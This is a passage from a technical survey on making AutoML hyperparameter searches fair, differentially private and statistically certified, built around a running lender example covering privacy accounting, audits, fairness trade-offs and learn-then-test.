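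A pipeline can also become fairer and still break its fairness limit, and a validation score that is better by chance can hide the violation. The bank-account study had no fixed fairness limit, so it can't show how often this happens. All these studies also tested on data from the same source as the training data, so they provide little evidence that their results would hold in a new region or a later year.

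### Groups and measures left out of the search

Constraining a search on one fairness measure does not guarantee fairness on the others. Nguyen and colleagues provide direct evidence, because they checked all four fairness measures after optimising each one. When the search targeted disparate impact (the ratio of the groups' approval rates), equal opportunity worsened or improved too little in seven of the 16 models. In three of those seven, both equal opportunity and accuracy got worse. In the other four, the trade-off between the two was worse than the crude baseline's.

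There is much less evidence about groups left out of the constraint. Cruz and colleagues measured fairness only across age groups, so their results don't show what happened to women or ethnic minorities. Such a group could suffer in the lender's case, where moving from configuration 31 to configuration 88 means 40 fewer mistakes among the 800 minority applicants but 160 more among the 7,200 majority applicants.

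Those mistakes might be spread evenly, raising the majority's error by about two points. But if 600 majority applicants were under 25 and all the extra mistakes fell on them, their error would rise by 27 points, while the majority as a whole, the minority and the full population would all stay within the 20% limit. Before accepting configuration 88, the lender should compare its errors with those of configuration 31 for age, sex and every other characteristic it can lawfully examine, including those without a fairness requirement.

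## Accounting for the privacy cost of the search

Every comparison between two configurations uses applicants' records, so a search can leak personal information even while it makes a pipeline fairer. Differential privacy limits the leak, but a guarantee for one training run doesn't cover a search of 200 runs.

### How a search leaks

Each trial of the lender's search uses personal data twice, first to train a model on 24,000 applications and then to score it on 8,000 others. Private training protects the people in the training data but not those in the validation data, whose outcomes determine the score.

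The settings the search chooses can reveal something about both sets of people. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, demonstrated this with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a line between two classes of points. They tuned the hyperparameter that controls how heavily training penalises points on the wrong side of the line, first on 40 artificial points and then again after adding eight outliers. The best value was about 8 with the outliers, whereas raising the value without them only made the classifier less accurate. Anyone who saw the search choose 8 could therefore infer that the outliers were in the data.

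The example is contrived, and eight people have a larger effect than one. But it is evidence against the common shortcut of tuning without privacy and then training one final model privately with the chosen settings, because the final run's $\varepsilon$ doesn't account for what those settings reveal about the data.

The lender can protect the validation applicants by adding noise to the scores. Suppose it counts the errors in each group and treats the group sizes as public. One applicant can change only one of these counts, by at most 1, so adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ to each count makes both private. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 errors, which is 0.35 percentage points of the minority's error rate and 0.04 points of the majority's. The minority's rate already has a sampling error of 1.4 points, so the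 noise in one private score adds little uncertainty. If training also satisfies $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so does the whole trial, because no applicant is in both the training and validation sets.

### Private training in brief

The usual way to train a model privately is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step in that direction. DP-SGD changes each step in two ways:

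$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{r}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for applicant $i$, $B$ is the batch size and $r$ is the learning rate. The software first clips any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, so that no applicant can move the weights very far. It then adds Gaussian noise $z$ large enough to hide any one applicant's contribution. An accounting program combines the privacy losses from all the steps into one $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The method also gives the lender more hyperparameters to tune, such as $C$ and $\sigma$.

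Gaussian noise always leaves a small $\delta$. The next calculations set $\delta$ to zero, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

### What 200 private runs cost

The privacy losses from separate analyses of the same data add up. With 200 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, simple addition gives a total of 100. One applicant's data could then make an outcome up to $e^{100}$ times as likely, so the guarantee is worthless. A tighter standard calculation, with $\delta$ set to one in a million, gives about 62, which is no better in practice.

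More careful accounting can't reduce the privacy loss of a search that always makes 200 runs. Suppose each run returns either a good model or a poor one. The chance of a poor model is 60% if a certain applicant is in the data and 36.4% if not, which is as far apart as $\varepsilon = 0.5$ allows. The search returns a poor model only if all 200 runs do, and the probability of that differs between the two cases by a factor of $(0.6/0.364)^{200}$, or about $e^{100}$.

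The chance of 200 poor runs is less than one in $10^{44}$, so this leak would never occur in practice, and a small $\delta$ can allow for it. *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Accounting across Interactive Computations* (2023) proves that picking the best of a fixed number of private runs then has a privacy loss on the order of $\varepsilon \ln(1/\delta)$, however many runs there are. For the lender, with $\delta$ at one in a million, the loss is about 7 times an unstated constant.

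Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, found a much cheaper method. It makes the number of runs random:

1. Pick a configuration at random, then train and score it privately.
2. Add the result to a list.
3. With probability $\gamma$, stop and release the best result on the list. Otherwise return to step 1.

With $\gamma = 1/200$, the lender still makes 200 runs on average. The total privacy loss is three times that of one run, or 1.5, so one applicant's data can make an outcome at most 4.5 times as likely.

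### Why stopping at random helps

The proof compares the chance of releasing a particular result with and without one applicant. Let $p$ be the chance that a single run produces this result, $p_0$ the chance that a run scores higher, and $p_1 = p_0 + p$. If the search makes exactly $j$ runs, it releases the result when no run scores higher and at least one run produces it. The probability of this is

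$$(1 - p_0)^j - (1 - p_1)^j$$

For a fixed $j = 200$, the formula raises any small change in $p_0$ or $p_1$ to the 200th power. When the search stops at random, it makes exactly $j$ runs with probability $(1-\gamma)^{j-1}\gamma$. Adding up over every possible $j$ removes the powers:

$$P(\text{release}) = \frac{\gamma\, p}{\left(p_0(1-\gamma) + \gamma\right)\left(p_1(1-\gamma) + \gamma\right)}$$

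In this formula, only $p$, $p_0$ and $p_1$ depend on the data. Each run is private, so one applicant can change each of them by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The whole expression can therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{3\varepsilon}$.

In the example of good and poor models, the random search returns a poor model with probability 0.74% if the applicant is in the data and 0.29% if not. The ratio is about 2.6, within the limit of 4.5. Nearly all the poor models come from searches that stopped after a few runs, and an outsider can't tell how many runs a search made.

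For the same reason, the lender must keep the other results and even the number of runs secret. An auditor who receives the complete search log learns much more than they would from the selected pipeline alone, and the figure of 1.5 doesn't account for that extra information.

### What random stopping costs in accuracy

The better guarantee has three drawbacks for the lender. If the total $\varepsilon$ must not exceed 0.5, each run must satisfy $\varepsilon = 0.17$, which requires more noise. The proof also assumes that every run draws its configuration independently, so it doesn't cover Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next configuration. Finally, the search may stop too soon, with nearly a 10% chance of ending within 20 runs at $\gamma = 1/200$.

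Liu and Talwar also analyse a search that stops at the first run to reach a target score, which reduces the privacy cost to $2\varepsilon$. The lender must know the target in advance, so this suits a lender with fixed limits on error. If no configuration can reach the target, the search never ends. A practical version eventually stops even if no run has reached the target, which adds slightly to the privacy cost.

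Papernot and Steinke generalise the random stop by drawing the number of runs from a family of distributions with a parameter $\eta$. They prove a total privacy cost of $(2 + \eta)\varepsilon$. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Liu and Talwar's rule, and $\eta = 0$ lowers the cost to $2\varepsilon$. However, a lower $\eta$ makes very short searches more likely. At $\eta = 0$, a search that averages 200 runs has about a 14% chance of stopping after one. The table shows the consequences for the lender, where a search "misses" if none of its runs is among the best 5% of possible runs.

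| Stopping rule | Average runs | Total $\varepsilon$ | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 200 runs | 200 | 100 | under 0.01% |
| Random stop, $\eta = 1$ | 200 | 1.5 | 8.7% |
| Random stop, $\eta = 0$ | 200 | 1.0 | 41% |
| Stop at a known target that 5% of runs reach | 20 | 1.0 | 0% |

A longer search reduces the chance of a miss. At $\eta = 1$, an average of 2,000 runs would bring it below 1% without raising $\varepsilon$. *Privacy-Computation trade-offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* (2024) proves that some trade-off between privacy and computation is unavoidable. If the privacy loss is limited to a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$, the number of runs must grow as a power of the reliability the lender wants.

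### Tighter accounting for DP-SGD

DP-SGD needs a different version of these results because its $\delta$ isn't zero. Papernot and Steinke use Rényi differential privacy, which measures an average difference between outputs instead of the largest one. A number $\lambda$, called the order, sets how much weight the average gives to rare outputs. If each run costs $\varepsilon$ at order $\lambda$, a search with a random number of runs $K$ costs

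$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon + (1+\eta)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\varepsilon + \frac{(1+\eta)\ln(1/\gamma)}{\lambda} + \frac{\ln \mathbb{E}[K]}{\lambda - 1}$$

where $\gamma$ again controls how soon the search tends to stop. As $\lambda$ grows, the last two terms vanish and leave $(2+\eta)\varepsilon$. At the moderate orders that suit DP-SGD, the cost rises with the logarithm of the number of runs, so doubling the length of the search adds little. Papernot and Steinke conclude that tuning may double or triple the privacy cost of a single run.

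Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, examined whether tuning really leaks as much as the general bound allows. They constructed an algorithm that leaks almost that much, so the bound can't be improved much for algorithms in general. For DP-SGD, they proved that tuning leaks less than the general bound allows. When they attacked the tuning process under realistic conditions, they found hardly any leakage beyond that of a single run. Even with their strongest simulated attacker, the leakage they measured was well below the general bound. A better attack might find more, so these results don't prove that tuning adds almost no leakage.

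Other work changes the search itself. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) proposes tuning on a random subset of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the full dataset, which reduces both privacy loss and computing time. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that also selects $\varepsilon$. The lender could try models at $\varepsilon$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and keep the most private one that is accurate enough. If that model was trained at 0.25, the total $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.5, even though the search had also trained less private models.

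Researchers still often leave the search out of their privacy accounting. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) and *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) both tune hyperparameters without counting the privacy loss, and acknowledge that this would be unacceptable with real personal data. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) is stricter with its comparison methods, reserving half of their privacy budget (the total leakage allowed) for choosing the learning rate. But it fixes their other hyperparameters after inspecting results across all its datasets. A lender that sees a small $\varepsilon$ in a paper or a vendor's documents should therefore ask which choices that value covers.

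### Alternatives to random search

Random search works badly when many hyperparameters matter. Sopa, Avella Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization*, propose a method called DP-GIBO that moves step by step from a starting configuration. At each step it does the following:

1. Test a few configurations, chosen to show which direction would reduce the validation loss.
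2. Use a Gaussian process to estimate that direction separately for each validation applicant.
3. Clip each applicant's estimate to a maximum length, average the estimates and add noise.
4. Move the hyperparameters a short way in the resulting direction.

DP-GIBO applies the DP-SGD approach to hyperparameters instead of weights. In a test that tuned 2, 10 or 20 penalties in a linear model, random search was competitive when there were two penalties but got much worse as the number grew. DP-GIBO's performance stayed close to that of the version without privacy noise.

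DP-GIBO handles only continuous settings, so it can't choose between a decision tree and a logistic regression. It also protects only the validation applicants. Sopa and colleagues assume that the training data are public or that training has its own privacy protection. Each new configuration the lender tries means another training run on the same 24,000 people, and because DP-GIBO learns from earlier results, Liu and Talwar's bound doesn't apply. If the search trained 200 models at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, simple addition would again give the training applicants a total $\varepsilon$ of 100.

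Training without tuning avoids repeated runs. Bu and Liu (2025), in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, rescale every gradient to the same length, so there is no clipping limit to choose. Every few steps, their method measures the loss at the current weights and at one point on either side, adds noise to the three values and fits a parabola through them. The lowest point of the parabola gives the next learning rate. To offset the privacy loss from these measurements, the method adds less than 1% more noise to the gradients. It replaces only part of an AutoML search, because it uses fixed values for the batch size, the number of steps and several other settings, and the lender still has to choose the features, the type of model and the decision threshold.

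Tuning on proxy runs instead of full training runs can also save privacy budget. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) transfers the best settings from these runs to the final model. The transfer itself uses no privacy budget, but any proxy run on private data does, so the paper accounts for the search and the final training separately and then combines them.

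Private testing addresses a slightly different task, going through a list of candidates and stopping at the first one that succeeds often enough. The lender could count a run as a success if its noisy scores meet both error limits. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) gives a method that keeps the total privacy loss at any $\varepsilon$ the user chooses, with $\delta = 0$, no matter how many candidates it rejects. This holds even if the candidates have a small $\delta$, as they do with DP-SGD.

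The method's accuracy is limited because it can only tell apart success rates that differ by a large enough factor. Suppose the lender has 200 candidates at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each, wants a total $\varepsilon$ of 1.5 and accepts a 5% chance of error. By the paper's formula, the factor is then around a billion, which makes the method useless. The paper's lower bound implies that no method could bring the factor below about 10. If each candidate satisfied $\varepsilon = 0.015$ instead, the factor would be between 2 and 4, but training would need far more noise. The lender would do better with a random stop or with Liu and Talwar's fixed target.

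### What a privacy audit can show

All these guarantees hold only if the software is correct. A mistake in the noise or the sampling can make the true leakage much larger than the stated $\varepsilon$. An empirical privacy audit tests for such mistakes by attacking the training procedure.

The auditor picks a test record, called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without. Each model gets a score, such as how well it predicts the canary's outcome, and the auditor guesses that the canary was in the data if the score exceeds a threshold. Let FP be the share of models trained without the canary that the auditor gets wrong, and FN the share of models trained with it. Differential privacy limits how accurate any such guess can be, so the error rates imply that

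$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{1 - \delta - \text{FN}}{\text{FP}}$$

The same holds with FP and FN swapped. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models of each kind and flags 120 of those with the canary and 30 of those without. If we ignore the tiny $\delta$, the formula gives $\ln(0.12/0.03) = 1.39$. After allowing for sampling error, the auditor can be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.86. If the lender claims 0.5, the claim is wrong, perhaps because of a bug or because the lender counted only one run of its search. If the lender claims 1.5, the audit has found no violation, but this doesn't confirm the claim, because a different canary or a better attack might still find one.

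Testing a complete search this way is expensive. With 200 runs per search, 2,000 searches would mean about 400,000 training runs.

Many auditors also introduce selection bias by trying several thresholds and reporting the one that gives the highest bound, which repeats the mistake of trusting the best of 200 validation scores. Dorseuil, Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, recalculated the results of earlier audits. Without a correction, the audits reported violations of the theoretical limit up to four times as often as their confidence level allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower. An auditor can choose the threshold on one set of models and calculate the bound on another, or use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed chance of error by the number of thresholds. If the lender's auditor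 had tried 20 thresholds, this correction would lower the bound from 0.86 to about 0.6, which still contradicts a claim of 0.5, but only narrowly.

The auditor also needs to know what the lender's $\varepsilon$ protects. Most software calculates $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a whole record, so it limits what an attacker can learn about whether someone was in the data. A borrower may care more about hiding a default from someone who already knows about the loan. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) show that the usual $\varepsilon$ overstates this protection, and their attacks extracted more than it permits. Measuring this protection requires replacing one record with another. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so it can at most double $\varepsilon$. A search with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1.5 might therefore guarantee only 3.0 for the borrower's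 repayment record.

### Equal guarantees, unequal leakage

Two models with the same correctly calculated $\varepsilon$ can still differ in how much they reveal. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used DP-SGD to fine-tune GPT-2 models on Enron emails and Llama-2 models on profiles of invented authors. They varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep $\varepsilon$ the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in quality, then tried to extract phone numbers from the GPT-2 models and the invented authors' genres from the Llama-2 models.

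At $\varepsilon = 8$, some Llama-2 models revealed the genre of more than 80% of the authors, while others revealed very little. This variation grew with model size, dataset size and $\varepsilon$. It is consistent with the theory, because $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on leakage and a model can leak much less.

In a regression analysis, larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more memorisation, and tuning for quality often made measured privacy worse. An AutoML search that maximises accuracy at a fixed $\varepsilon$ could therefore favour models that leak more, much as architecture searches favoured networks that were easier to attack. The size of the effect may differ for a loan model, since these experiments tested text generators.

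One consequence for regulators, according to Hu and colleagues, is that a model with $\varepsilon = 4$ might fail a set of extraction tests that a different model with $\varepsilon = 8$ passes. The lender therefore has to test the pipeline it plans to use. If it uses the results to choose between pipelines, the tests become part of the search and add to the search's privacy cost.

### When privacy and fairness conflict

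Private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trace this finding to a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who attributed it to clipping. A model that has seen few examples of a group tends to make larger errors on it. These errors produce longer gradients, which clipping shortens the most. Suppose gradients have length 4 for the lender's minority applicants and length 1 for the majority. The minority is a tenth of the applicants but contributes 31% of the total gradient length. With a clipping limit of 1, its share falls to 10%, so the model learns less from the group on which it makes larger errors. Later studies found the effect even when groups differed only slightly in size, and some found that the larger group lost more accuracy when its cases were harder to learn.

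In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that private training had made models less fair mostly because they were poorly tuned. Earlier experiments had trained private models with hyperparameters that worked well without privacy. When de Oliveira and colleagues tuned the private models directly, privacy did not necessarily make the results less fair. If this held generally, an AutoML search could solve the problem without knowing which group anyone belonged to.

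Demelius and colleagues tested the idea on four tabular and two image datasets, mostly at $\varepsilon = 5$, with up to 384 combinations of settings for each private method. Tuning the private models directly often balanced accuracy and fairness better than reusing old settings, but it didn't reliably remove the unequal loss. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure. On the Adult income data, privacy widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks people that the 2023 study used. A variant of DP-SGD designed to reduce the unequal loss also depended heavily on its settings. The lender should therefore tune its private models directly but still measure each group's errors, and it must count the tuning in its privacy budget.

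Privacy noise also makes unfairness harder to measure. To keep the whole search at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ with Liu and Talwar's method, each trial must satisfy $\varepsilon = 0.17$. The privacy noise in the minority's measured error then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, on top of the 1.4 points of sampling error. Privacy noise barely affects the majority's measured error. A strict privacy limit therefore makes the search more likely to accept a configuration that breaks the minority's error limit.

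The lender can also build both requirements into training. This is difficult because DP-SGD clips each person's gradient separately, while a fairness gap depends on everyone in a group. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a method called RaCO-DP. For each batch, the method counts the model's predictions by group and outcome and adds Laplace noise to the counts. Each person adds at most 1 to the counts in total, so the noise can be small. The method then calculates every fairness gap from the noisy counts, without using more of the privacy budget, and raises the penalty on any gap that exceeds its limit. The lender sets these limits directly instead of guessing a penalty weight.

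On four standard benchmarks, RaCO-DP achieved a better combination of accuracy, fairness and privacy than the best earlier method. It also worked with a neural network and with 18 subgroup constraints at once. Small groups remain difficult because the noise distorts their measured rates more. In a batch of 2,400 of the lender's applicants, about 240 belong to the minority, and noise with a scale of 10 typically shifts their measured approval rate by about six points, compared with less than one point for the majority. These errors partly cancel over many batches. However, the method limits the gap only on the training data, so the lender still has to check the finished pipeline on other applicants.

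## Certifying the selected pipeline

A pipeline can meet every limit on the validation data used in the search and still break one on new data. Certification means showing that the selected pipeline meets a limit, either by proof or with a stated chance of error. The lender has kept 8,000 applications out of the search for this purpose. A statistical test on them can certify that the pipeline meets a limit on average error, but a limit that must hold for every possible input needs a mathematical proof.

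### Why the best score misleads

Suppose that all 200 of the lender's configurations have a true error of 21%, so none meets the 20% limit. On 8,000 validation cases, each measured error varies around 21% with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points. A single configuration has a 1.4% chance of measuring 20% or less. But if the 200 measurements were independent, the lowest would average about 19.75%, and there would be a 94% chance that at least one configuration appeared to pass. The effect is larger for the minority, because with 800 cases and the same true error, the lowest of 200 independent measurements would be about 17%.

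Real configurations are scored on the same applicants and make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the selection effect. If the measured errors had a correlation of 0.75, the lowest would average about 20.4%, and the selected configuration would still appear to pass nearly one time in five. The lender doesn't know the correlation, so it can't add a fixed correction to the best score. It has to measure the error again on applicants whose data played no part in the choice.

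### Learn-then-test

The standard method for doing this with many candidates comes from *Learn then Test* (2021). It has five steps:

1. Fix a list of $K$ candidates without looking at the calibration data.
2. Assume that each candidate is unreliable, meaning that its true error is above the limit $\alpha$.
3. Measure each candidate's error on the calibration data and calculate a p-value, which bounds the chance of a result this good from an unreliable candidate.
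4. Accept the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.
5. Deploy any accepted candidate. If there are none, deploy nothing.

A common p-value uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its true value. If $\hat{R}$ is the measured error, then

$$p = \exp\left(-2n\,\max(\alpha - \hat{R},\ 0)^2\right)$$

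The simplest correction is the Bonferroni rule, which accepts a candidate only if $p \le \delta/K$, where $\delta$ is the total chance of error the lender allows. Each unreliable candidate then has at most a $\delta/K$ chance of passing. There are at most $K$ of them, so the chance that any passes is at most $\delta$, however similar the candidates are.

With 200 candidates and a total error of 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.025%. Solving the formula for the margin below the limit gives

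$$\alpha - \hat{R} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The margin is 2.3 points on all 8,000 cases and 7.2 points on the minority group of 800. A pipeline therefore passes only if its measured rate is at most 17.7% overall and 12.8% for the minority group.

Checking a pipeline against several limits needs no further correction. The pipeline is acceptable only if it meets all of them, so the lender can use the largest of the pipeline's p-values. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) proves this and also shows that the lender can, without weakening the guarantee, choose among the accepted candidates by any rule, such as taking the one with the lowest overall error on the same calibration data.

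The 5% applies to the procedure, not to any particular pipeline. If 100 lenders test lists on which every candidate is unreliable, at most about five will accept one, and all of those acceptances will be wrong.

### How large a group has to be

The margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so halving the margin takes four times as many people. The table gives the smallest group that can pass a 20% limit at a total error of 5%, using the Hoeffding p-value.

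| Measured error in the group | One candidate | 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 14,979 | 41,471 |
| 17% | 1,665 | 4,608 |
| 15% | 600 | 1,659 |
| 10% | 150 | 415 |

These are minimum sizes. If a pipeline's true error equals the pass mark, its measured error will exceed the mark about half the time, so the lender should plan for larger groups.

Hoeffding's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1, so it is conservative for right-or-wrong decisions. An exact binomial test calculates the chance of each possible number of errors directly. With 200 candidates, a pipeline could pass the exact test with up to 121 errors among the 800 minority applicants (15.1%), compared with 102 under the Hoeffding p-value. The exact test reduces the group sizes in the table by about half for 200 candidates and by about 70% for one candidate.

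The test still can't certify a pipeline for very small groups. With 200 candidates and the Hoeffding p-value, a pipeline can't pass for a group of fewer than 104 people even if it makes no mistakes. If the lender tests a single candidate, that candidate can pass for a group of 50, but only with at most one mistake. A good pipeline also has to pass 30 tests if the lender sets limits for 30 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. With a 90% chance of passing each one independently, it would pass them all only 4% of the time.

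Certifying a limit on the gap between two groups takes even more data, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the lender wants to certify that approval rates in the majority and minority differ by at most five percentage points. With one candidate and the Hoeffding approach, the measured gap must be below about 0.4 points. With 200 candidates, the lender can't certify the limit even if the measured gap is zero.

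The lender can enlarge a group by moving people from training to calibration. Moving another 800 minority applicants would reduce the margin for 200 candidates from 7.2 points to 5.1. But it would also reduce the number of minority applicants left for training from 2,400 to 1,600, which could raise the error the lender is trying to certify.

### Pareto testing

The lender could reduce the minority's margin to 4.3 points without more data by testing only the search's winner, but it would have no alternative if the winner failed. Fixed-sequence testing allows several attempts without dividing the 5% among them. The lender puts its candidates in order before it sees the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. A false acceptance can occur only if the first unreliable candidate on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

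Pareto testing uses one part of the data to estimate the Pareto front and rank the configurations on it from most to least likely to meet the limits. It then runs the fixed-sequence test on only those configurations, using separate data. The lender can use its validation set for the first stage, because that set is separate from its calibration set.

Take the three configurations from the earlier example, and assume that they have the same error rates on the calibration data as they did in the search:

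| Order | Configuration | Majority error | Minority error | Largest p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 18.4% | 14% | 0.03 | Accepted |
| 2 | 88 | 16.8% | 19% | 0.85 | Rejected, testing stops |
| 3 | 31 | 14.6% | 24% | 1.00 | Not tested |

Configuration 140 passes, although it would have failed if the lender had tested all 200 with the Bonferroni rule. Configuration 88, which looked best during the search, measures within the limit but too close to it to pass with a group of 800. With a fixed sequence, however, one unlucky failure near the start prevents the lender from testing good candidates further down.

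Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on a scheduler that shares a wireless network's capacity among users. The scheduler had to keep the average delay below 10 milliseconds for one class of user and below 12 for another. Pareto testing controlled both delays. When learn-then-test controlled only the first, the selected configuration broke the second limit in 83% of runs, and when it controlled only the second, the configuration broke the first limit in 87%.

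A variant arranges the candidates in a graph based on which ones people expect to be more reliable, so that a candidate that fails blocks only those that depend on it. The guarantee holds even if those expectations are wrong. But it limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted candidates that are unreliable, rather than the chance of accepting any unreliable candidate. This is less useful to a lender that will deploy a single pipeline, because if it accepts 20 and picks the one with the best score, that one may be unreliable.

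### Limits on large losses

An average can hide rare but severe failures. A lender may be able to absorb many small losses but not a few large ones, so it might require that at most 10% of loans lose more than \$5,000. This is a limit on a quantile, the value that a given share of cases stay below. In symbols, the quantile risk is

$$R_q = \inf\{t : P(L \le t) \ge 1 - q\}$$

where $L$ is the loss on a loan and $q$ is 0.10 here. The lender can test this limit by counting the loans that lose more than \$5,000 and treating each as an error, with a limit of 10%.

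For other measures, the lender needs a way to compute an upper confidence bound from the calibration data. The p-value is the smallest chance of error at which that bound is at or below the limit. This extends learn-then-test to any measure for which someone can derive a valid bound.

In another test on the wireless scheduler, controlling the average delay at 10 milliseconds selected a configuration that met the limit, but more than a tenth of packets waited longer than that. Controlling the 90th percentile instead reduced that share to a tenth or less. It also happened to lower the average, because the first method had chosen a more aggressive configuration of those it accepted.

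### Testing in stages

Learn-then-test normally evaluates every candidate on all the calibration data at once. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) points out that this takes substantial resources when each evaluation needs a large simulation or a field trial. Adaptive learn-then-test instead works in rounds, drops poor candidates early and stops when it has accepted enough.

An ordinary p-value doesn't allow this, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment inflates the chance of error. The adaptive version uses e-values, which work like the winnings of a gambler who bets that a candidate is reliable. The gambler starts with 1 and after each case multiplies the stake:

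$$E_t = E_{t-1}\left(1 + \mu(\alpha - L_t)\right)$$

Here $L_t$ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and $\mu$ sets the size of the bet. With $\alpha = 0.20$ and $\mu = 0.375$, a right decision multiplies the stake by 1.075 and a wrong one by 0.7. If the true error is exactly 20%, the average factor is 0.8 × 1.075 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If the error is higher, the gambler loses on average. The chance that the stake on an unreliable candidate ever grows from 1 to 4,000 is therefore at most 1 in 4,000, which is the Bonferroni level for 200 candidates at 5%.

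The lender can accept a candidate as soon as its stake reaches 4,000. If the true minority error is 14%, this typically takes about 680 minority cases. The bet size may change as results come in, but each bet can depend only on past cases.

Farzaneh and Simeone tried adaptive testing on 20 scheduler configurations, usually testing the one with the largest stake so far. Under a limit on the false discovery rate, it took about 150 rounds to find half as many of the reliable configurations as random testing found in 2,000 rounds. Under the stricter rule against any false acceptance, it took about 335 rounds to find that many. The lender would gain less, because it already knows the outcomes of its 8,000 calibration loans. Adaptive testing would help more if the lender had to wait for new loans to end.

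The lender can also reduce the number of known outcomes it needs by estimating others. An automated evaluator, such as another model, predicts the outcomes of many recent loans. The lender uses the loans with known outcomes to measure the evaluator's average error and subtracts it. In a simulation by Farzaneh and Simeone, this method accepted 94% of the reliable schedulers with 80 known outcomes, compared with 59% when using known outcomes alone. But they built the simulated evaluator from slightly distorted true results, so the test is weak evidence of how much a real evaluator would help.

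### When every candidate must be trained

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes learn-then-test as starting from an already trained model. Farzaneh and Simeone also limit their scope to settings that can be changed after training, such as a decision threshold, because retraining a large model for every option takes too much compute. The mathematics doesn't require this limit, and in their own experiments they train each candidate once on separate data. But applying the method to an AutoML search requires some extra rules.

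The certificate applies to a trained model, not to its configuration. Many teams retrain the selected pipeline on all their data before deployment. If the lender did this with its 40,000 applications, it would have a new model with no certificate and no unused data to test it on. D'Amour and colleagues found that even changing the random seed can alter how a model behaves. The lender must therefore save the trained pipelines and deploy the one that passed.

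Cross-validation scores can't replace the calibration test. They average the results of several models, each trained on a different part of the data, and none of these is the model the lender will deploy. The search has also used these scores to choose among configurations.

If the search drops weak configurations early, the lender has no finished model to test for them. It can test the partly trained versions, but a pass wouldn't apply to them after more training. Settings that need no training are much easier to include in the test. Trying ten decision thresholds for each of 200 models makes 2,000 candidates but raises the margin for the minority only from 7.2 points to 8.1.

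The lender also needs a plan in case nothing passes. Suppose it allows 2.5% error for a first list of 200 and 2.5% for a second, which it will use only if the first list fails. The margin for the minority is then 7.5 points in each round. This works if the developers learn only that nothing passed in the first round. If they look at which applicants each pipeline got wrong and design new configurations to fix those errors, the calibration data become part of the search, and the second round needs new applicants.

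### How often ordinary tuning fails

Farzaneh and Simeone compared learn-then-test with ordinary tuning, which returns the configuration with the lowest measured error or delay. They repeated each comparison on 100 random splits of the data and allowed a 20% chance of error.

| Experiment | Configurations | Limit | Ordinary tuning broke it | Learn-then-test broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing | 12 | 20% error | 53% of runs | 3% of runs |
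| Wireless scheduling | 256 | 10 ms average delay | 66% of runs | no runs |

The 53% is hard to explain from the details in the monograph. The one run it describes in full used 10,000 calibration images. Four classifiers were wrong about 16% of the time, four about 20% and four about 30%, and both methods chose the same classifier from the best four. With that many images, ordinary tuning would almost never miss a four-point difference. The failures must come from a different set-up, probably with far fewer images, but Farzaneh and Simeone don't state the calibration size for the repeated runs of either experiment.

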